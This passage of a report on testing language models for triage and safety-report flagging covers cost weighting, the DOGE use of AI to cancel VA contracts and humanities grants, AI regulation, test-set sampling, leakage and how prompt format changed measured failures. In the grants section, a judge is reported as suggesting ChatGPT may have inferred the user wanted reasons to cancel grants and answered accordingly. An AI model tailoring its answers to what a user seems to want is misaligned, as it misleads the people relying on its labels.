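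The mix of patients matters as much as the costs. Gabriel and Olawuyi deliberately made half of their invented patients emergencies to stress the models. Suppose instead that 2% of patients are emergencies, 18% need referral that day and 80% can stay. With the same error rates and the balanced costs, the small Llama has the lowest cost per patient, at 0.60 to 0.68, against at least 0.70 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.75 for Claude. Yet this model referred 77 of 100 emergency patients to hospital later that day instead of immediately. It ranks first because emergencies are so rare in this mix that its lower costs on other patients outweigh its errors on emergencies. Most clinicians would rightly refuse to use such a model. A hospital should therefore set a minimum sensitivity alongside its cost ratio, and a later section discusses where to set it.

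IyawoBench also shows how much a model's score can depend on the definition of a miss. In the first version of the benchmark, an answer about an emergency patient counted as safe unless the model advised keeping the patient at the health centre. All three models score 100% on that measure, but the small Llama scores 23% if only immediate referral counts as correct. A delay of a few hours can be fatal for a patient with bacterial meningitis, so the stricter measure is the one to use for emergencies.

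### Veterans' contracts

Two US government cases from 2025 show what can happen when people don't define the task first. Both involve the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut federal spending.

In March 2025 a DOGE software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Lavingia had no experience of healthcare or government and finished the first version on his second day. The tool used a general-purpose OpenAI model to classify each contract and flagged more than 2,000 as "munchable", its label for unnecessary contracts. ProPublica obtained the code and the list, and found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing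 device used in cancer research.

ProPublica also reviewed the prompts with experts in AI and government procurement. The main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care. The prompt listed some examples of such care but did not define "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant". The model also had to flag services that VA staff could perform, but the prompt included no information about the staff. Under these instructions, the model flagged contracts for internet service as several steps removed from patient care, which is a fair reading even though hospitals need an internet connection.

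The tool also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. For one contract, the model found none of the details the tool asked for but still labelled it munchable, assuming it covered administrative work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Under the definition in the table above, the model could have labelled it "cannot tell".

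The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, because it took the wrong figures from the text. The government publishes the correct values in a database, so there was no need to use a language model to find them.

Nobody seems to have agreed on how harmful the errors would be. ProPublica found that the prompt's only corrections for past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one section was probably there because a colleague had found the tool not aggressive enough. A team that corrects only misses will get more and more false alarms, and here a false alarm could mean cancelling a contract that a hospital needs.

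The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff review every cancellation decision. Lavingia said that no contract was cancelled without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. ProPublica could not establish how many cancellations the tool caused, and the VA might have cancelled some of the two dozen anyway. But human review works only if the reviewers have time. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract on DOGE's list, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

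### Humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds research, archives and public projects in the humanities. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects, and marked many "not applicable". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review.

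Fox gave ChatGPT the grants marked "not applicable." The federal court's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), quotes his prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, give a reason, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. According to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026), he submitted 1,162 grants this way.

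ChatGPT received only a short description of each grant from a spreadsheet, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, but the reason it gave mentioned only plastics, waste and local officials. It also answered "yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they offered insight into Jewish thought. It gave the same answer for a project to digitise antique medical books with paper flaps, on the grounds that filling a gap in digitisation would promote "inclusivity".

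McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the wording of the prompt is enough to explain many of the answers. Under a criterion as broad as "relate at all", any project about a people, a religion or a culture can qualify, and those are the main subjects of the humanities. The wording does not explain the plastics grant, which looks like an error. If Fox had labelled even fifty grants by hand and compared his answers with ChatGPT's, he would probably have noticed both problems.

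The final list gave a "DEI rationale" for each grant. Nobody told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written many of these rationales. McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald knew the grants best and could see the errors, but he could not correct them, so he was a human reviewer in name only.

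Better labels would probably have saved few grants. The plaintiffs say Fox and Cavanaugh then turned to the roughly 400 grants from the Biden administration that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and cancelled most of those too. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. A written definition of the task would have had to name the decision that depended on the label, which would have made it obvious that the label had little effect on which grants were cancelled.

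In May 2026 the court ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because the government had penalised grants for their viewpoint. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) quotes the ruling, DOGE had used "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" to disqualify grants. Finally, DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel them. ChatGPT's answers served as evidence of how DOGE chose the grants, but the cancellations would have faced the same objections if every label had been accurate. The case therefore illustrates a badly defined task, but is a poor precedent on the accuracy of AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*,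 the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

### Who is responsible for the new use

The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The ruling concerned constitutional law and doesn't bind a hospital, but rules on AI and medical devices also tend to make whoever introduces a new use responsible for it.

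The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit. It places most duties on a system's provider, normally the company that developed it, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists deployers among those who can become providers in this way. A hospital could change a system's purpose by writing a new prompt, and would then have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its new purpose.

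Whether this happens depends on the task, because "high-risk" is a legal category. Annex III of the Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which covers a drafting model that starts to assign urgency levels in an emergency department. Sorting portal messages is a less clear case, since most are not emergencies. But software that informs decisions about a patient's treatment can count as a medical device in Europe, and a device that needs an outside assessment before sale is also high-risk under the Act. Flagging safety-event reports appears to fall into neither group, because the reports describe past incidents and the flag does not guide anyone's treatment.

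These boundaries are harder to apply to general-purpose systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that their intended purpose and risk category can be difficult to determine. Under draft Commission guidance, as described in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers of multi-purpose systems should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or the high-risk duties will apply to them.

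The original provider would normally have to help the new provider with information about the system, but the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that this obligation does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have a manufacturer's duties for a model it did not build, and no right to the documents that would help it fulfil them. It should read the exclusions in its contract before spending money on tests.

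The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and so to emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, among which National Law Review lists medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules on medical devices already apply, so the postponement does not allow a hospital to run an untested triage tool in the meantime.

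In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, it is meant for health professionals and lets them independently review the basis of each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance still excludes time-critical uses, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time to check the software's reasoning. This is a particular obstacle for emergency triage.

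A hospital can't keep a general-purpose model to its intended use just by telling it to stay within the rules. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates as a device. Both readily did so in a range of clinical scenarios, though neither had FDA authorisation as a decision-support device. Both models are now old, and the study didn't assess whether their advice was correct, but the results suggest that prompt instructions are a poor way to limit a model's use. The hospital has to control which questions staff can put to the model and what they do with the answers.

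In the United Kingdom, a drafting tool may already be a medical device before anyone uses it for triage. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes applies to tools that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Under that guidance, software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. Device status covers the purpose the manufacturer declared, so evidence submitted for summarising consultations would not cover deciding which patient is urgent.

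The model's maker may also set limits. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. The hospital group's plan seems compatible with this as long as the safety team reads the unflagged reports within 30 days. If the team stopped reading them, the model alone would determine which reports go unread, and the group could breach its contract as well as its own definition of the task.

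The law probably requires very little of the hospital group, because its task appears to be outside the device rules and the EU's high-risk list. No regulator is likely to ask for test results, and the model's maker has never tested the model on the group's reports, so the group has to validate it itself. The task definition should also name the person who will decide whether the results are good enough, preferably someone other than the manager who proposed the idea.

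## Building the test set and working out its size

The hospital group next needs a test set, a collection of past reports with reference labels for scoring the model. The simplest way to make it resemble the model's future work is to sample at random from all reports filed at all of the group's sites over a whole year. The sample will include two-line reports, reports full of abbreviations and complaints about a broken printer. These should stay in, because the specialists receive them too.

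Researchers often filter out such cases. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, tested models on records from a children's emergency department. They kept 353 of about 117,600 visits, all with usable entries for the complaint, vital signs, examination and medical history. They needed complete records to compare several input formats on the same patients, and they say their results are probably an upper bound. They also left out children who were so ill that they bypassed normal triage, and those with mainly psychiatric problems, so the results don't show how the models would handle either group.

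### The mix of cases

Williams, Zack and colleagues ran one of the largest early tests of a language model on triage, reported in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (2024). They drew 10,000 pairs of patients from 251,401 adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Staff had assigned the two patients in each pair different levels of the Emergency Severity Index. GPT-4 correctly identified the more urgent patient from their histories in 8,940 pairs, or 89%. On a subsample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and a resident physician 86%.

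The five levels can be paired in ten ways, and Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of each kind. Pairs of level 1 and level 5, which GPT-4 got right almost every time, therefore counted as much as pairs that are harder and far more common. Weighting the ten results by how often each pairing occurs among real visits lowered accuracy to 83%. The one significant weakness Williams and colleagues name is in telling level 4 from level 5 (68% accuracy), and they think it unlikely to cause harm. But GPT-4 also got a quarter of the pairs of level 2 and level 3 wrong, and the boundary between those levels separates patients in danger from stable ones.

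*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on children with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and found an accuracy of 73%. It paired visits at random, so common pairings of triage levels counted most. Half of the pairs set level 3 against level 4, and the model got 65% of those right. If all ten pairings had counted equally, as they did in the 89% figure for adults, the same answers would have given about 81%. Using the same kind of weighting for both studies reduces the gap between them from 16 points to between 8 and 10.

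The hospital group will have the same problem if it asks staff to suggest test cases, because people remember the clear disasters. Drawing cases at random avoids this, but the group should still report results for clear and borderline cases separately.

### Only what was known at the time

An article in ACEP Now (2024), a magazine for emergency physicians, raised a different objection to the 89%. GPT-4 had read text from completed notes, which did not exist when the nurse chose the triage level. The article overstates this slightly by including the physician's examination and assessment, because Williams and colleagues extracted only the complaint, the history and the patient's answers about other symptoms. But they acknowledge that a physician writes the note after triage, when there has been time to ask more questions and the patient's condition may have changed. GPT-4 also lacked the vital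 signs, which the nurse had. The study therefore doesn't show whether 89% is too high or too low for a model at the triage desk.

This problem is called leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines it as the use, during development, of information that is unavailable for the target prediction. It can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three simple models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the models gave the higher score to the one who died about 97% of the time. But staff finalise these codes after discharge, and the most informative ones included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict something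 about a hospital stay, 37 had used codes from that stay.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned triage levels first from completed records and then from conversations between a nurse and a patient. They were scored by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger errors count more. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 on the records, and all did worse on the conversations. On 50 conversations where the models could choose when to answer, the best one scored 0.295, while three clinicians scored around 0.9. A hospital that tested only on completed records would not have noticed this gap, although the true gap may be smaller because a language model wrote the conversations and clinicians seldom agree so closely about real patients.

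Under the hospital group's definition, the model receives only the report as staff filed it, so the group should export the first saved version, before anyone added comments or corrected the severity field. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance, then using the time the system stored each item to determine what was available at that moment. If a nurse records on 10 March that a patient died on 3 March, a model run on 4 March would not have had that information. If the system keeps only the latest version of a report, the group would have to strip out later additions by hand, or start saving first versions now and test in a few months.

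Some information is available in time for the model to use but exists only because a clinician has already spotted the danger. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives the example of an unplanned lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In a safety-event report, the equivalent would be "I have informed the medical director". The model can be allowed to use that sentence, because future reports will contain it too. But it may then do best on events that somebody has already escalated. The group should therefore also calculate sensitivity on the reports without such a sentence.

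### Keeping part of the set untouched

The team should split its reports into a development set, which it uses to write the prompt, compare models and choose a cut-off, and a test set, which someone outside the team keeps. The team runs the final version on the test set once. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research with machine learning, warns that results become over-optimistic when information from the test set gets into training, and notes that clinical data often contain many samples from one patient. If two nurses report the same fall, both reports should go in the same set. Chen and colleagues could not group their reports by patient because the anonymised data had no patient identifiers.

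Teams that would never train a model on test cases may still adjust a prompt until the model gets those cases right, which has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 20 severe reports, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 85%. Each prompt has about a 4% chance of finding all 20 reports by luck. If the prompts' results were independent, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one prompt found all 20. Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same reports, so the real chance is lower, but the best score is still likely to overstate that prompt's true sensitivity.

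Narang and colleagues chose their model and prompt using 1,000 notes and left some of those notes in the evaluation. The reused notes made up less than 1% of the data, so the overlap hardly matters. Aljohani and colleagues compared nine models and six input formats on their 353 test cases, chose one model for further training, and tested the trained model on the same cases. Training cut disagreement with the nurses from 52% to 26%. That drop is far too large to be an effect of selection, though the true figure may be slightly higher than 26%.

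A model may also have seen public test cases during its training. The Emergency Severity Index handbook publishes practice cases with official answers, and the Reddit messages in PMR-Bench are public too. Users of a commercial model usually can't check its training data, so a high score on such cases could partly reflect memorisation. Internal reports largely avoid this problem, provided nobody has pasted them into a service that trains on user input. Practice cases are also a poor substitute for real ones. When Aljohani and colleagues trained their model only on cases from the handbook, it rated 37% of real paediatric cases as more urgent than the nurses had.

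### Where the reference labels come from

The easiest labels to obtain are the decisions staff made at the time, but these reflect staff habits and mistakes made under pressure. Aljohani and colleagues used the triage nurse's level as the reference label, both for the test and for most of the training. They warn that a model trained this way may reproduce existing practice, which makes its errors hard to tell apart from the nurses'. At their hospital, the over-triage rate for level 3 routinely exceeds 25%. Emergency physicians have begun to review the test cases, and they agreed with the nurse on 74 of the first 100. The trained model also agreed with the nurses 74% of the time, but the published results do not show whether its levels match the physicians' when they disagree with the nurses.

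Specialists may also have missed severe events in past safety-event reports. Chen and colleagues had 101,239 reports and assumed that the 98,564 never sent to the committee were not severe. If specialists overlooked a severe event, a model that also misses it is scored as correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that future studies review a sample of the reports that specialists did not escalate. The hospital group needs such a sample too, because it wants the model partly to catch what staff overlook.

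Experts on a panel have more time than a busy nurse, but they may disagree. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals to rate the harm in nine incidents described to them. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21. For an allergic reaction to contrast dye, 124 nurses chose severe harm or worse and 161 chose a milder rating. People who do this work regularly are more consistent. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which quality, risk and safety managers reached a kappa of 0.45. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers who coded harm in patients' complaints reached 0.63, but this is a weighted kappa and not directly comparable with the other figures.

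Later outcomes, such as admission, intensive care or death, depend less on anyone's opinion. Narang and colleagues used them to check both the staff and the model. When only one child in a pair was later admitted, the staff's triage levels identified that child 91% of the time and GPT-5-mini 85%. For time in intensive care and death within 30 days, the model did at least as well as the staff, though only 217 pairs involved a death. Outcomes can also mislead, because admission depends partly on a hospital's own practice and good treatment hides how urgent a case was. If a nurse correctly sends a patient straight to surgery and the patient recovers quickly, a label based on the outcome may count the nurse's decision as over-triage.

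A safety-event report may be written before the patient's outcome is known. For example, a nurse reports a fall with no visible injury, and two days later a scan shows bleeding in the brain. No reader could have classified that report as severe on the day it arrived. The group should record two labels for each report, one for the severity the text supports and one for what happened to the patient. It can use the first label to test how well the model interprets the text, and compare the two to see how many severe events it can hope to catch from first reports.

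For the text label, two specialists should read each report separately, without seeing the model's answer or the severity the reporter chose, and a third should settle any disagreement. The group should keep all the original labels. When severe harm is rare, the percentage of reports on which the specialists agree is not very informative. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), pairs of general practitioners checked prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm. The pairs agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 records, but doctors who report harm that rarely would agree on about 92% by chance, so kappa was only 0.12.

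Agreement is more useful when measured on the reports that at least one specialist called severe. Suppose each specialist calls 10 of 1,000 reports severe, and 6 are the same. They agree on 99.2% of all reports but on only 6 of the 14 that at least one of them called severe. The group can then score the model against the final labels on all the reports, and again on only those where the specialists agreed from the start. If most of the model's errors are in the disputed reports, the definition of "severe" probably needs work before the prompt does.

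Rare labelling mistakes can also badly distort the result. Suppose the specialists recognise all 100 severe reports but wrongly label 1% of the other 9,900 as severe. That adds 99 false labels, so a perfect model would appear to find only 100 of 199 severe reports, a sensitivity of about 50%. Having another specialist reread every report labelled severe would take about 200 extra readings and catch most of these mistakes.

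### What 1% prevalence does to the figures

Suppose the labels are right and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which is better than either of the cut-offs considered earlier. On a year's reports it would give these results:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model flags the report | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
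| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 of 585, or 15.4%, although it would be about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of severe and other reports. Accuracy is 94.95%, below the 99% for flagging nothing, so a group that judged by accuracy would reject the model. But under the agreed weighting, which counts each missed severe report as 50 false alarms, the model's errors total 10 × 50 + 495 = 995, less than half of the 2,200 for the present menu.

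### How many severe reports the test needs

Specificity is easy to measure because non-severe reports are plentiful. With 1,000 of them, the margin of error around a specificity of 95% is less than 1.5 percentage points. Sensitivity depends only on the severe reports, and a random sample of 2,000 reports contains about 20 of those.

Suppose the model finds all 20. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, which is absurd, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that such approximate methods cannot be applied when a study has seen no adverse events. A better approach is to ask how low the true sensitivity could be without making this result very surprising. If the true sensitivity is s and the severe reports are a random sample, the chance of finding all n of them is s multiplied by itself n times, or sⁿ. By convention, a result with a chance below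 5% counts as surprising. The lowest sensitivity that is still compatible with a perfect score, L, therefore satisfies

Lⁿ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 20, L is 0.861, so the group can be 95% confident that the model finds at least 86% of severe reports, but can't rule out that it misses one in eight.

To find the number of cases for a chosen L, take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln L.

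For L = 0.95 this is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513 = 58.4, so the model has to find 59 out of 59 severe reports to show a sensitivity above 95%. If 1% of reports are severe, a random sample of 5,900 would contain 59 severe reports on average, but nearly half of samples that size would contain fewer. At five minutes a report, one specialist would need about 490 hours to label all 5,900.

If something has not happened in n cases, its true rate is probably no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A model that has missed none of 60 severe reports may still have a true miss rate of 5% (3/60).

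A single miss considerably increases the number of severe reports the test needs. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence at each number of misses, using the same reasoning but with the chance of getting that many or fewer.

| Misses in the test | To show sensitivity above 90% | To show sensitivity above 95% | Random reports needed for the 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 5,900 |
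| 1 | 46 | 93 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 12,400 |

The group has to choose a row before the test, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding reports until the result is good enough. A good model would probably fail the smallest test. With a true sensitivity of 98%, it would find all 59 severe reports only 30% of the time, but it would have a 55% chance of missing no more than 2 of 124. The hospital group has only 100 severe reports a year, so a test with 124 would use more than a year's supply, even before any are set aside for writing prompts. Each subgroup that the group wants to check separately needs its own severe cases.

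If the model finds 90 of a year's 100 severe reports, the lower bound is about 84%. The people who agreed on the cost ratio should decide whether that is enough.

### Adding severe cases and reweighting

The group can save a lot of reading by deliberately including more of the reports that are likely to be severe. Reports that a committee has already reviewed are the obvious source, but on their own they are a distorted sample. Chen and colleagues tested on both committee-reviewed reports, 39% of them severe, and the full stream. When they sorted the committee-reviewed reports by the severity that reporters had picked, the top 200 contained 41% of the severe ones. A random order would have found 37%, because this test set had only about 535 reports. In the full stream, the top 200 contained 21% of the severe reports, compared with 1% for a random order. The reporters' ratings therefore help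 somewhat in sorting ordinary reports, but hardly at all in sorting those that specialists already suspect.

The solution is to include all of the likely cases and a random sample of the rest, then weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. McFadzean and colleagues did this with prison records. Doctors reviewed the 6,294 records of prisoners at higher risk of harm and a random 853 of the other 8,732. They found 233 harms among the higher-risk prisoners and 14 in the random sample. Each sampled record represented about ten, so the 14 became an estimated 143. Reviewing only the higher-risk records would have missed about 38% of the estimated harms.

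In the hospital group, reporters mark 260 reports a year as severe, of which 60 really are. The other 9,740 contain the remaining 40. Suppose the specialists label all 260 and a random tenth of the rest, which makes 1,234 reports, or about 100 hours' reading for one person. Each report from the random tenth gets a weight of 10, the number of reports in its pile divided by the number sampled. The results might be:

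| | Marked severe (all 260) | Not marked (974 of 9,740) | Raw total | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 60 | 4 | 64 | 100 |
| Severe and flagged | 57 | 2 | 59 | 77 |
| Not severe | 200 | 970 | 1,170 | 9,900 |
| Not severe but flagged | 120 | 39 | 159 | 510 |

The raw figures give a sensitivity of 59 out of 64, or 92%, and a positive predictive value of 27%. With the weights, sensitivity is 77% and positive predictive value is 13%. The model in this example is good at finding severe reports that staff had already marked as severe but poor at finding those they had not. This is hard to see in the raw figures because they include so few of the severe reports that staff had not marked.

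The weighted sensitivity is unbiased but imprecise, because 40 of the 100 weighted severe reports come from just four real ones. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100² ÷ (60 × 1² + 4 × 10²), or about 22. The 64 severe reports therefore give roughly the same precision as 22 drawn at random, which is close to that of the test with 20 severe cases.

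The group can do better by searching the unmarked reports for words such as "died", "fracture" and "intensive care". Suppose the search returns 1,000 reports, including 30 of the 40 severe ones. If the specialists read all of these, plus the 260 marked reports and a random tenth of the remaining 8,740, they label 2,134 reports. The effective number of severe cases rises to about 53, close to what 5,900 random reports would provide. The random tenth will contain only about one severe report, but it is still essential because it is the group's only check for severe reports that both the reporter and the search missed.

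## Making the test resemble the real task

The hospital group can get a misleading result even if its test set has the right reports and sound labels, because a model's answers also depend on the wording of the prompt, the answers it may choose from, the information it receives and the person who supplies that information. In 2026, two groups of researchers reached very different conclusions about one widely reported failure, largely because their tests took different forms.

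### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes was to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it did this (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

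In one study, researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by varying the patient's race and gender, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 960 responses.

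Each message ended with instructions for ChatGPT Health to explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

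Three physicians set the reference labels using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and on those ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was correct in 93% of responses to level B vignettes and 77% of responses to level C, but only 35% for level A and 48% for level D. In the other 51.6% of level D responses, it under-triaged by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

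Some summaries overstate the effect of the remark from a relative or friend. In the vignettes where the physicians accepted either of two levels, 13.3% of responses with the remark differed from the model's baseline answer, compared with 3.3% without it. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with a single correct level, under-triage was lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

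According to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, OpenAI said that it continuously updates the model and that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer is a weak defence for a product that offers advice on urgency. The objection about typical use is more serious, because few patients list their symptoms under headings and ask for a single letter.

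A referee had made the same point before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the fixed format to make the scoring reproducible and had not tested other prompts. They added the requirement to answer with a letter to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real users would probably get worse advice, because the vignettes were complete and clearly written.

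### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 51.6% under-triage rate is 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four vignettes. The vignettes described two patients, one having an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the patient with ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

Treating the 64 responses as 64 separate patients gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too small because the 16 variants of a vignette describe almost the same patient and mostly got the same answer. For example, ChatGPT Health answered C for 15 of the 16 variants of the asthma case without measurements. The study gives good evidence that the product misjudged this asthma patient by the physicians' standard, but very little evidence about how often it misses emergencies in general. One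 referee made much the same criticism of all 960 responses.

The measured under-triage rate also depends on which emergencies are tested. In another 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either C or D, so advice to wait a day did not count as an error. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the rate among real users, because nobody chose the six conditions to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

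### A letter or an answer in prose

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to find out how much the format had contributed to measured triage failures. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

For the first study, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models answered them under exam-style instructions like the original ones, and again as plain patient messages with no instructions about the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them.

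The asthma scenario showed a much larger effect. The researchers kept its content fixed and ran each model 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free answer. When forced to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of the 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6. When they could answer freely, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models did so in every run in both formats. A hospital that tested only Claude would therefore have seen no effect of format. If it had tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only with forced letters, it might have concluded that the model did not recognise a severe asthma attack.

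The first study used new cases and changed several things at once. Even so, an earlier version of the paper, which contained only that study, concluded that the format, not the models' capability, caused the failures. For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats, leaving out the relative's remark and the obstacle to care. They had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced.

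| How the case was written | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

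This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt, and the best format used a patient's wording but required a letter answer. Three of the six models caused the average drop in free text, losing between 4 and 9 percentage points, while the other three hardly changed. The researchers therefore withdrew their general claim that natural interaction improves triage.

The second study also bears on the argument that real users would get worse advice. Putting the vignettes in a patient's words, with all the facts kept, did not lower accuracy when the model had to choose a letter. Missing facts were a bigger problem. In free text, the models were right on 84.7% of the vignettes with measurements and 72.6% of those without. ChatGPT Health showed the same pattern in the original study. On vignettes with one correct level, it was right on 77.9% of those with measurements and 54.6% of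 those without.

### Scoring prose on a four-point scale

Comparing free-text answers with letter answers requires converting each free-text answer into a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

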